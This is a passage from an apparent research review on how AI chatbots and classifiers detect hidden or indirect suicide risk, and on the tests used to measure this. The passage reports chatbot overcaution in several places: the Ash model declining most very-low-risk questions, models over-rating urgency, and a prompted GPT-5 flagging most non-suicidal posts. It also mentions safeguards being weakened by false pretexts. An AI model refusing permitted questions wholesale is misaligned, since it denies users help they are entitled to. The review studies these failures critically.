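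The 20% detection rate also has to be interpreted alongside the false alarm rate. If the detector catches 20% of concealers and flags only 1% of people not at risk, it does much better than chance, and the two groups' writing must differ by a total variation distance of at least 0.19. If it also flags 20% of people not at risk, it does no better than flagging people at random.

### More text, memory and other people's posts

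The simplest source of extra evidence is the rest of the conversation. An ambiguous request is easier to interpret if the user wrote half an hour earlier that they could see no way forward. Bloom and colleagues found that some of the entries their tools missed, such as references to a past attempt that used no suicide-related words, made sense only to a reader who knew the person's earlier entries or clinical history. The added loss of privacy is fairly small, since the chatbot has to process the conversation anyway, but a safety classifier that scores the conversation produces a new and sensitive inference about the user's health.

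Memory across sessions extends the same idea. It should help most with people who are open one evening and guarded the next, and not at all with someone who has never revealed anything. The privacy risk is greater, because the company must keep a record of a person's worst moments, which a shared account or a data breach could expose. An old remark could also bias how the system interprets harmless questions much later. OpenAI keeps short notes for a limited time, which reduces these risks but discards some of the history that would show a slow change.

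Shimgekar and colleagues' Reddit study directly tests longer histories. It compares 500 people who posted on r/SuicideWatch with 500 controls. From the first group, the model received only what they had written before their first post there, about ten posts each on average. Two psychologists reviewed 150 of these histories and found no explicit suicidal content in 87% of them, and only vague or indirect distress in the rest. The researchers also mapped who commented on whose posts, ranked each user's contacts by their centrality in this network, and gave the model posts by the top ten.

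| What the model read | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own posts | 84% | 85% |
| Own posts and comments | 79% | 78% |
| Own posts and comments, and others' replies | 76% | 77% |
| Top contacts' posts only | 83% | 74% |
| Own posts and top contacts' posts | 90% | 90% |
| All of the above | 71% | 56% |

The order of the posts carried some of the information. When the researchers shuffled them, the best version's accuracy fell from 90% to 79%. But adding more text often made the results worse. Unlike a perfect detector, a real model can become less accurate when given irrelevant text. This one also cut off each input at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so comments may have pushed out more useful posts.

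These results look far better than the weak signs described earlier would suggest. A detector that catches 90% of one group and flags about 10% of the other implies a total variation distance of at least 0.8 between them. Part of that gap probably has little to do with hidden intent. The controls had never taken part in a mental health forum, which makes them easier to tell apart from the other group, and their contacts were presumably less likely to use such forums too. The model may have partly learned to recognise a community. The researchers chose contacts without looking at what they wrote about, but that doesn't remove this difference.

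More importantly for concealment, everyone in the first group later disclosed, posting on r/SuicideWatch within 1.5 days of their last post elsewhere. Many may therefore have already been close to speaking openly. The data also come from April 2019 alone, and some users may have posted on the forum before then. The study is good evidence that people can leave traces shortly before they disclose, but it cannot show whether people who never disclose leave the same traces.

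A chatbot could not easily copy the most successful version, because a private conversation has no network of commenters around it. To get one, a company would have to link the chat to the user's social media accounts and read posts by other people who had never agreed to help assess a stranger. Shimgekar and colleagues describe inferring risk in people who chose not to disclose it as a fundamental ethical dilemma. They also expect an observer effect, where users who know about the inference change what they write or stop writing. Bloom and colleagues similarly worry that teenagers might move to platforms with less monitoring. In terms of the formal limit, monitoring that people resent could reduce the difference that detection depends on.

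### Sending doubtful cases to a stronger model

Many systems try to save money by using a small model for easy texts and passing doubtful ones to a larger model. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. In the first stage, a small language model settled about 68% of Reddit posts. Long posts and those with uncertain scores went to a second stage, where either several large models with different instructions voted or simpler classifiers weighed features such as distress and hints of farewell.

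This arrangement can miss users who conceal intent. The first stage may confidently clear a short, convincing denial because it is neither long nor ambiguous, and the stronger model then never receives it. The second stage did very well on indirect posts, but a language model wrote all 1,605 of them and every one was labelled suicidal. A program that flagged every post would have had perfect sensitivity on that set, so the result doesn't measure false alarms.

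Song and colleagues told GPT-5, a model from 2025, to treat any doubt as a sign of suicidal intent. It then caught nearly every suicidal Reddit post, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 82% of the non-suicidal posts, which came from a forum for teenagers. An instruction like this raises sensitivity by raising the false alarm rate, which is the only way of raising it that the formal limit always allows.

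Bloom and colleagues tested a second stage on real phone entries. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, reviewed the entries that the word list had flagged and looked for serious, current, first-person statements. It found 65% of them, but only 34% of the entries it selected were such statements. Even so, the entries that passed both stages distinguished teenagers with a suicidal history from the others better than the word list alone. Newer models would probably sort jokes from serious statements more accurately. But a second review can only improve how a system interprets the text, because it adds no evidence about the person. If the second stage runs at another company or involves human readers, more parties also see the user's words.

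### Asking the user

Unlike a classifier reading old posts, a chatbot can ask a user directly about suicidal thoughts. This gives people who have been hinting, or waiting for someone to notice, a chance to disclose. If asking led a quarter of the concealers in the earlier example to speak openly, 62.5% of users with suicidal thoughts would disclose them, and overall sensitivity would rise from 57.5% to about 67%. To get the same gain without asking, the detector would have to nearly double its sensitivity on concealers, from 20% to 39%.

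The evidence suggests that asking patients about suicide does not worsen their risk, and discussing it often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts, according to *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*. Many people still fear that asking will do harm. In a survey cited in the review, 65% of ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might worsen participants' risk. In a small study it describes, 17 of 20 patients with bipolar disorder did not find the discussion distressing. This evidence comes from clinicians and researchers who asked people they were responsible for. It makes harm from a chatbot's question seem less likely, but a chatbot asks many more people, often with nobody present to deal with the answer.

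Clinicians have not settled how to ask about suicidal thoughts, either. In *Effective communication in eliciting and responding to suicidal thoughts*, McCabe, Garside and colleagues (2016) found plenty of evidence on what to assess but little on how to ask about it. The subject also does not always come up. In *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017) screened 319 video-recorded outpatient visits in British mental health care and identified exchanges about suicidal thoughts in 77 of them.

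When a chatbot asks users whether they are having suicidal thoughts, a "yes" is much stronger evidence than a "no". Few people who aren't suicidal say that they are. Nearly everyone without suicidal thoughts will say "no", but so will many people who have them, as the patients in Busch and colleagues' hospital charts did. Suppose that 100 users have worrying conversations and 30 of them are having suicidal thoughts. The chatbot asks all 100, and half of the 30 deny it, as do the other 70. That makes 85 denials, of which 15, or 18%, are false. A denial therefore lowers the probability of suicidal thoughts from 30% to 18%, which is useful but far from reassuring. A system that cleared everyone who said "no" would miss 15 of the 30 users with suicidal thoughts.

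Professional risk ratings also offer limited reassurance. McCabe, Garside and colleagues cite a British inquiry which found that most people who died by suicide had been rated low risk at their last contact with mental health services. If services rate most patients low risk, many deaths will occur in that group even when the ratings are somewhat informative, but the finding is still a reason not to treat a low rating as proof that a patient is safe.

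In privacy terms, asking is the most open of these methods, because users know what the system is checking for and can decline to answer. But the nurse and the novelist must explain themselves, and an honest "yes" becomes a sensitive record that may lead to an unwanted response, as many of Knorr and Ammerman's participants feared.

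## Tests on indirect and concealed risk

Researchers usually test chatbots by writing messages from imaginary users and grading the replies. Most such studies in the 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* sent a single scripted message. The researchers decide how much the user reveals, from a full case history to a question about suicide or a few discouraged remarks about work. There is considerable evidence on users who speak openly, less on users who hint, and very little on users who deliberately hide their thoughts.

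### Full case histories

A vignette, or short written case, can give a model everything a clinician would want to know. Lauderdale and colleagues used vignettes about US military veterans to compare ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini with mental health care providers. According to the narrative review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026), the chatbots as a group underestimated risk in the most acute cases and overestimated it in the least acute. Their treatment plans reflected a veteran's long-term risk but not the immediate risk. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran, so it missed no one who needed it but showed no ability to distinguish between patients. The review also covers a study by Elyoseph and Levkovich in which an early version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt.

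More recent models tend towards caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, most of them released in the previous year. The cases covered nine types of psychiatric problem, one of which was suicidality. The researchers chose 28 combinations of a problem and a danger, and GPT-5.4 wrote four versions of each, ranging from routine to emergency. Another model turned each of the 112 cases into a message from the patient or a relative, typically more than 500 words long. The chatbot then had to choose how soon the patient should get care, and the message contained every fact it needed to do so.

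The chatbots rated the urgency too low in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%), but in all 23 they still recommended an assessment within 48 hours. Because the test used only 28 emergency cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%. Far more often, the chatbots rated the urgency too high, as they did in 763 of the 1,259 non-emergency trials (61%). Some of those ratings are debatable, because two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Microsoft, which employs two of the authors, paid for the clinicians' ratings.

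When the chatbots missed an emergency, their explanations often acknowledged that the person had deteriorated badly but justified a lower urgency by the absence of active suicidal intent, current violence or another standard sign of an emergency. The messages in this test were complete, so those signs really were absent. A chatbot that reasoned the same way about a user hiding suicidal intent would treat the user's silence as evidence of safety. The chatbots' reported confidence would not help identify such a mistake, since it was high in all 23 errors.

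### Explicit questions

A question about suicide may reveal nothing about the person asking. In *Evaluation of alignment between large language models and expert clinicians in suicide risk assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues used 30 such questions, on topics ranging from national statistics to lethality. Thirteen clinicians rated each question on a five-point scale from very low to very high risk. The researchers then asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini), Claude (3.5 Sonnet) and Gemini (1.5 Pro) each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, while all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Replies to the intermediate-risk questions were less consistent.

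The clinicians rated each question by how much harm a direct answer could do. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) misdescribes the very-high-risk questions as ones that suggest the user might be at very high risk. A toxicologist may ask a question rated very high, and someone in danger may ask one rated low, such as where to find support online. A chatbot can therefore match the ratings by refusing the toxicologist and answering the person in danger, without detecting anything about either of them.

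The narrative review concludes that chatbots match clinicians adequately when risk is very low or very high and fail at intermediate risk. This fits the results of McBain and colleagues well, but not those of the veteran vignettes, where the errors occurred at the extremes. The vignette study compared ratings of a person's risk, while McBain and colleagues recorded which questions a chatbot would answer.

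In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026, using both the ordinary chatbot websites and the programming interfaces that developers use to build other products on the same models. The models directly answered very-high-risk questions in 4.6% of trials on the websites and 24.8% through the programming interfaces. For high-risk questions, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. So a good deal of the caution users see comes from safeguards that companies add around the model, and another company's product may lack them.

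GPT-4o mini sorted the 30,000 replies into direct and non-direct, and its labels matched those of human coders on 289 of a sample of 300. The sorting seems reliable, but the categories are of little use for judging detection. Only two of the 30 questions mention the writer's own despair or suicidal thoughts. In one of them, the user reports having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Four of the five websites answered it directly at least 90% of the time, while Grok's never did. A direct answer is usually better for this question but may be dangerous for one about lethality, so an overall rate of direct answers mixes good replies with bad ones.

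### Hints without a statement

Researchers have to decide what counts as a hint of suicidal thoughts before they can test whether a model notices it. For *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSuiMind, a set of 1,308 texts. They drew on a psychological test that uses reaction times to measure how readily people associate themselves with words about death or life, and on the study of automatic negative thoughts, such as seeing any result short of perfection as total failure. They combined these patterns with sources of distress such as unemployment, bullying and grief, and with situations from Reddit posts. A language model then wrote texts that hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating them.

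Li and colleagues kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal ideation. This is a sensible quality check, but it excludes the hardest cases, because a text was dropped if even one annotator missed the hint. Also, no real person wrote the texts. A reaction time measured in a laboratory doesn't show how the same person would write to a chatbot, so the hints are partly a language model's prediction of what suicidal people would say.

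Li and colleagues sent the texts to eight models and used GPT-4 as a model judge, grading the replies in place of a clinician. GPT-4 counted a reply as appropriate only if it avoided making negative feelings worse, went beyond general reassurance, and encouraged the user to seek professional or social support rather than depend on the AI. It also scored each reply out of 100, and scores below 60 counted as harmful. In a second round, the researchers first warned the models that the person had been expressing existential concerns about purpose and belonging, and told them to respond carefully.

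| Model | Appropriate, no warning | Appropriate, with warning | Harmful, no warning | Harmful, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.7% | 87.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 64.1% | 53.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 34.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 62.8% | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.2% | 48.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.9% | 36.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
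| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8% | 35.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

Li and colleagues take the low rates of appropriate replies as evidence that most models struggle to detect implicit suicidal ideation. However, these rates measure whether the replies were appropriate, not whether the models detected the risk. A chatbot could detect the risk and reply with care, but still fail because it didn't suggest talking to anyone. Another could pass without detecting any suicide risk if it recommends friends and a therapist to every user who sounds unhappy.

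The results with the warning are a further reason to doubt that the models failed mainly because they missed the hints. If they had, the warning should have helped, but the share of appropriate replies fell for six of the eight models. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of them, which is why Li and colleagues conclude that explicit warnings improve performance. A possible explanation for both results is that the warning, which did not mention suicide, made the models gentler but also more inclined to discuss the meaning of life than to point the user towards help.

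Every text in DeepSuiMind is a positive case, so the test cannot measure false alarms. Song and colleagues' set of indirect posts, described earlier, has the same limitation. Newer models have also replaced all eight models tested. The figures show how much those models differed on the same texts, but not how a current chatbot would do.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of openness more cleanly. It used eight stories about users who develop delusions, each with an explicit and an implicit version of 12 user messages. The first three messages were the same in both versions. In the rest, the explicit user stated the delusion and the intention to do harm, while the implicit user disguised them as plausible, harmless requests. GPT-4o mini judged whether each of the last six replies clearly told the user to seek professional, medical, psychological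 or social support.

The eight chatbots offered such support an average of 2.89 times out of 6 in the explicit versions and 1.55 times in the implicit ones. Results varied at least as much between models as between versions. Across all the stories, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.69.

Both conversations in each pair follow the same story, so the difference is probably due to how the user expressed it. But the test is mainly about delusions, and only some of the stories involve self-harm. Others end in financial ruin or property damage, where a chatbot has less obvious reason to recommend support. The 64 pairs of conversations repeat the same eight stories with different models, so the result is better evidence about these stories than about indirect language in general. The test also didn't include users without delusions, who could send several of the same implicit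 messages, so we don't know how often the chatbots would have told them to seek help.

A model's response may depend on what a hint is about as well as how subtle it is. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that one model, OLMo-2-32b, responded differently depending on which risk factor a user expressed. An average over many kinds of hint can therefore hide poor responses to one kind.

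### Simulated users with a set level of openness

A fixed script cannot show how a user would respond to a good question from a chatbot, because the next message is the same whatever the chatbot says. Some researchers therefore use simulated users, which are language models told to play a person with a given level of risk and openness. In principle, researchers can then keep the person's level of risk constant and change only how much the person reveals.

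VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, comes closest to this design. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked whether its automated grading agreed with clinicians. All ten authors work for and hold equity in Spring Health, the mental health company that publishes the test. The clinicians who rated the conversations also work there, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their ratings more alike.

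Clinicians wrote ten profiles of fictional adults, each with a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a level of disclosure (low, moderate or high). GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 each played all ten people in conversations with three chatbots, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They judged whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and kept within the proper limits of an AI. Several language models then rated the same conversations using the same form.

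The chatbots often failed to guide users to help or to ask about suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o, as the judge, rated 50 of the 90 conversations "high potential for harm" for how the chatbot guided the user to human care, most commonly because the chatbot had not both offered mental health resources and encouraged the user to turn to someone they trusted. It gave 45 conversations the same rating because the chatbot had not confirmed whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. The user showed no sign of risk in some of the 90 conversations, so the chatbots failed to confirm this in more than half of the conversations where they needed to ask. When GPT-4o and the clinicians disagreed on this point, GPT-4o was more often the lenient one.

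The model judges' sensitivity, the share of the clinicians' "high potential for harm" ratings that a judge also gave, ranged from 77.4% to 84.9%. Anyone who relied on a judge alone would therefore miss between 15% and 23% of what the clinicians considered potentially harmful. Sensitivity here measures how well one model spots another model's harmful behaviour, not the share of suicidal users that a chatbot would notice.

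The grading was fairly reliable by the usual standards. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and GPT-4o scored 0.81 with their majority view. However, the clinicians' most common disagreement was also the widest possible, between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians more about users who disclosed a lot than about those who disclosed less, though these subgroups were small. If this pattern holds, automated grading is least reliable for the users whose risk is hardest to detect.

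The bigger problem is that the simulated users did not follow their instructions on how open to be. When the clinicians rated how much each user disclosed, only 36.5% of their 178 ratings matched the assigned level. With three equally common levels, random ratings would match 33% of the time. Most of the mismatches (88 of 113) were one level apart, but chance would also produce many of those on a three-point scale. Comparing the low- and high-disclosure profiles would therefore reveal little about the effect of openness, because the users may not have differed much in how open they were.

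Clinicians identified the assigned risk better, matching it in 71.6% of 208 ratings. In 53 of the 59 mismatches, the clinician rated the risk lower than the profile specified. The language model may have played a person in danger unconvincingly, or it may have played a guarded person so well that the clinicians missed the danger. For a study of concealment, the second would be a success rather than a fault in the simulation, but the ratings do not distinguish between the two.

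The clinicians also gave the simulated users middling ratings for realism, averaging 3.4 out of 5 for how they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for how they communicated. Their comments suggested that repetition was the least realistic feature, and Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to reduce it. Bentley and colleagues also accept that a valid test has to systematically include users who disclose little, because their risk is the hardest to detect.

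### Current models and gradual disclosure

In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models. Of their 200 simulated patients, 160 had at least one active risk (suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse) and 40 had none. The researchers developed the cases from accounts that people with experience of such risks had given for an earlier study, *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. They tested 33 models from 14 providers with various instructions and settings, for a total of 125 versions. GPT-4o played every patient and was also the judge. Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer is one of the two lead authors, paid for part of the work.

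The 125 versions averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement, which covers recognising and interpreting risk. They averaged 79.9 for exploring the risk, for instance by asking about its immediacy, the person's history and what might protect them. Exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Claude Fable 5 scored highest for the two combined, at 96.1. Longer reasoning did not improve this combined score on average.

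These results are much better than those in VERA-MH, but they don't show that chatbots have improved by that much. The tests use different patients and grading rules, and K-Bench seems to be easier. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 95.7 overall, about three points below the best of the newer models, so K-Bench can identify a poor chatbot but is less useful for finding the limits of a good one.

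The patients in K-Bench also reveal their risks gradually, as their instructions require, so a chatbot that patiently asks sensible questions will usually learn what it needs to know. This is a useful test of delayed disclosure, which is common, but it doesn't test how a chatbot handles a person who has decided to tell it nothing. Disclosure style was one of the 122 variables in the design, but Vowels and colleagues don't break down the results by it. They also give no false alarm rate for the 40 patients without risk.

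Vowels and colleagues checked whether their simulated patients were realistic by comparing their language with 50 real conversations between users and a mental health chatbot called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. The studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone who presented with risk, so the comparison used only simulated patients without risk. The result supports the realism of ordinary conversations about mental health, but does not show whether the simulated patients at risk talk, hint or hold back as real people do.

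### Tests with statements that are not suicidal

A test needs negative cases to show whether a model can distinguish people with suicidal ideation from those without it or is just cautious with everyone. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) used 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some with suicidal ideation and some without. They inserted the statements into transcripts of psychotherapy sessions and synthetic conversations, at points from the beginning to 200 turns in. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then judged whether suicidal ideation was present.

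The models performed worse as the conversations grew longer. Larger and newer models did better overall, but they also declined. The clinicians did equally well at the beginning and after 200 turns, although eight of the nine proprietary models still outperformed them at 200. The models' decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and it was steepest when that content was adversarial. Repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts. A chatbot that recognises a suicidal statement in a short test may therefore miss the same statement when someone makes it late in a long conversation.

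Kalinich and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number from 0 to 1. The clinicians averaged 0.86. Because the score merges two kinds of error, it doesn't give the false alarm rate. Suppose that half of the 400 statements contained suicidal ideation. A reader who missed 28 of these 200 and raised 28 false alarms would score 0.86. So would one who caught all 200 but wrongly flagged 65 of the others, and one who missed 49 and raised no false alarms. Chatbots that made these different mistakes would need very different follow-up procedures after a flag.

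The task also differs from detecting hidden intent because the models had to recognise ideation in a particular statement, and a user who conceals suicidal thoughts may never make such a statement. The triage test by Weilnhammer and colleagues has more systematically matched negative cases, with each emergency paired with a routine version of the same kind of problem. But the patients in this test, or their relatives, tell the chatbot everything.

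### How the scoring leaves out concealment

VERA-MH and K-Bench both include guarded users, but they grade chatbots on their responses to what those users say. Under the VERA-MH rules, all five ratings become "not relevant" if the user says nothing that indicates possible risk and the chatbot raises no false alarm. A chatbot would therefore lose nothing for missing immediate risk that a simulated user hid completely. It could even score worse for asking about suicidal thoughts, because the rules class an unnecessary safety question as suboptimal.

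K-Bench uses a similar rule. It sets the risk level to "none" if the chatbot has explored a possible risk and the patient has denied it, and the judge then skips the remaining questions about that risk. A false denial therefore affects the score in the same way as a true one, much as in the Reddit datasets described earlier, so the rule excludes the people whom a test of concealment would need to count.

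Researchers could instead grade the chatbot against the risk level in the simulated user's instructions, whatever the user says. Accepting a false denial would then count as a miss, but the result would depend on how a language model portrays someone hiding suicidal thoughts. The test will make detection look too easy if the simulated user leaves more clues than real people do, and too hard if it leaves fewer. The total variation distance that limits detection would be between the messages a language model writes under two sets of instructions, which may be very different from the distance between the messages of two groups of people.

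In published tests, giving chatbots a false reason for a question has weakened their safeguards, though newer models resist these tests better. *Beyond Simulations* repeats tests of this kind. A test of detection would have to pair each user who gives a false reason with one who gives the same reason truthfully, such as a nurse preparing a training session. A chatbot that refuses both may prevent some harm, but it hasn't detected which of them is at risk.

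Eventually such a test would need real people whose state of mind researchers have established independently. Knorr and Ammerman offer a possible model, because their participants later reported whether they had denied or understated suicidal thoughts. Researchers could ask consenting chatbot users the same question after a month of conversations and compare the answers with a detector's assessments from that time. Some people would still not admit to what they had hidden, but those who did would provide conversations in which a real person concealed suicidal thoughts, which none of these simulations has.

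## Detection in chatbots already in use

The main weakness of simulated users is that they may not write like people at risk. Real conversations avoid this problem, but researchers have to judge from the text how suicidal the user is, whereas they know how suicidal a simulated user is supposed to be because they wrote its instructions.

### The audit of Ash

The company Slingshot AI built the chatbot Ash for mental health support. In *Beyond Simulations*, a team led by Caitlin Stamatis audited a random sample of 20,000 Ash conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December.

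Ash has two independent ways of detecting suicide risk. The company trained the conversational model to recognise signs of risk and offer crisis resources. A separate safety classifier screens what the user types. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks those flags. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. A user at risk therefore goes without these resources only if both systems fail.

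For the audit, the team added a model judge that users never encounter. It read each finished conversation four times and decided each time whether to flag it for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. They also checked whether Ash had offered crisis resources in its replies.

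| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm confirmed | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but no crisis resources from Ash | 3 | 0 |

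The team raised the threshold between the two batches because the psychologists could not keep up with the false alarms. In September, when one flag was enough to prompt a review, 231 of the 276 conversations they read (84%) contained no suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In December, 33 of 68 (49%) contained neither. A higher threshold could leave a real case unread if it gets only one or two flags. The September batch is somewhat reassuring, because the team found no conversation among the 318 with one or two flags in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources.

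In total, the psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation as the session ended. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no crisis line. In the third, Ash calmed the user but did not mention crisis resources. The user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

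The team reports a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. This rate is low partly because the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found nothing and 456 that they never read because the classifier had already detected them. Among the confirmed cases, the rate is 3 of 80, or 3.8%. If all 456 unread conversations were real cases too, it would be 3 of 536, or 0.6%. The true rate among the real cases that the judge flagged is between these two figures.

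The same numbers show how much Ash depended on having two systems. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier would have found only 85% of the 536 real cases that the judge flagged. The conversational model covered most of the cases the classifier missed. For example, one user had a private shorthand for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in that shorthand, the classifier did not react, but the conversational model recognized it and offered crisis resources.

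### The random sample of 600

All of these figures depend on the judge, because the psychologists read only conversations it had flagged. To find out what the judge missed, the team drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random. Clinicians read them without knowing the judge's or the classifier's results.

The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six conversations. At the December threshold, the judge flagged all six and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 594, for a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a PPV of 54.5% (6 of 11). Ash offered crisis resources in all six.

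The design is good, but with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. A judge that catches 54% of cases on average would still catch all six about one time in 40. The team also calculates that a user at risk went without crisis resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But the clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in only 1% of conversations, so a failure rate close to that limit would mean that Ash failed a large share of the users who needed those resources.

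The 100% is the sensitivity of the judge, not of Ash's safeguards. The judge reads conversations after they have ended, so it can't help users during them. The audit includes no false alarm rate for the safeguards, so we don't know how often Ash offered a crisis line to people who didn't need one. A chatbot that offered one to everyone would also have covered all six cases.

Ash may be overcautious. The team also gave its conversational model the 30 questions about suicide that McBain and colleagues used. The model directly answered only about 5% of the questions that clinicians rated very low risk, while GPT-5 answered all of them. The team accepts that "indiscriminate avoidance" is one possible explanation.

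Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which also helped fund the research of a fifth. The conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the team notes that these users may differ from others in distress, trust and engagement. Trust matters most for concealment, because someone who is hiding suicidal thoughts is presumably less willing to let researchers read their conversations.

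### The missing evidence on concealed cases

The clinicians who read the random sample had the same text as the judge. If a user hid suicidal thoughts completely, neither would have found any risk, and the audit would have counted the conversation as a correct negative. The 589 correct negatives may include an unknown number of these conversations.

If the judge missed six users with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, it would have caught 6 of 12, a sensitivity of 50%. If it missed 12, its sensitivity would be 33%. Both numbers are plausible, because slightly more than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour in Hallford's meta-analysis had told nobody, although people who choose a therapy chatbot may be more open with it.

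If clinicians read 6,000 conversations instead of 600, they would estimate the judge's sensitivity to visible cases much more precisely, but they would still learn nothing about the hidden ones.

The judge's instructions also limit what it can catch. They warn that people at risk often speak indirectly and that denial can coexist with genuine risk, but they also describe a user's explicit promise not to act as a strong protective factor. In most cases, the judge is not supposed to flag a user who makes such a promise, engages with the therapy and seeks help, even if the user has passive suicidal thoughts. The judge receives notes on earlier sessions as background, but the instructions say a flag is probably unjustified if nothing in the current session is worrying by itself. The judge will therefore usually not flag a user who was open last week but is guarded today. These rules reduce false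 alarms, which the instructions describe as deeply harmful, but they also make the judge more likely to miss people who conceal their intent. The team calibrated the judge against psychologists' ratings, so the psychologists may also tend to accept a denial.

To measure how many concealed cases a system misses, researchers need evidence from outside the conversation. They could choose consenting users at random and have a clinician who has not seen the conversations interview each of them. The sample would have to include users the system had not flagged, since interviewing only flagged users would reveal false alarms but no misses. The interviews would have to take place within a day or two, because suicidal thoughts can pass quickly.

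Participants would need a reason to be more honest with the interviewer than with the chatbot. The prospect of a phone call was the most common reason for denying suicidal thoughts in Knorr and Ammerman's study, and researchers who learn that someone is in danger can hardly ignore it, so some participants would probably hide their thoughts from the interviewer too.

Such a study would have to be large. To estimate sensitivity among people who conceal suicidal thoughts to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 100 such people. If 1% of users were hiding suicidal thoughts during a given conversation, researchers would have to interview about 10,000 users to find them. They could interview fewer by including a larger share of the users whose conversations seem ambiguous, as long as they also interviewed some of the others and weighted the results.

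Hospital and death records would add evidence that does not depend on what anyone admits. They are better suited to testing prediction than detection, because a person who attempts suicide in March may not have been suicidal in January. They can also make a correct flag look like a false alarm if a banner leads someone to call a crisis line and that person never attempts suicide.

### OpenAI's estimate of how many users are at risk

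OpenAI estimates from the text of conversations that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations in real traffic. OpenAI calls the result an initial analysis and warns that it may change materially as the methods improve.

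OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. This figure includes hints, while the 0.15% figure for users leaves out people who only hint at suicidal thoughts. Neither figure includes people who successfully hide their thoughts, so 0.15% is not an estimate of how many ChatGPT users are suicidal.

Small errors could greatly change the estimate, even if it is read only as a count of explicit signs. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those false alarms alone would produce an estimate of 0.10%, two-thirds of the published figure. The Ash judge wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the conversations without suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.8% of ChatGPT users, the false alarms alone would be more than five times the published estimate. OpenAI must therefore have used a much stricter system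 or corrected for its errors, and a stricter system misses more people. The company acknowledges this tradeoff but does not report the system's sensitivity or PPV.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

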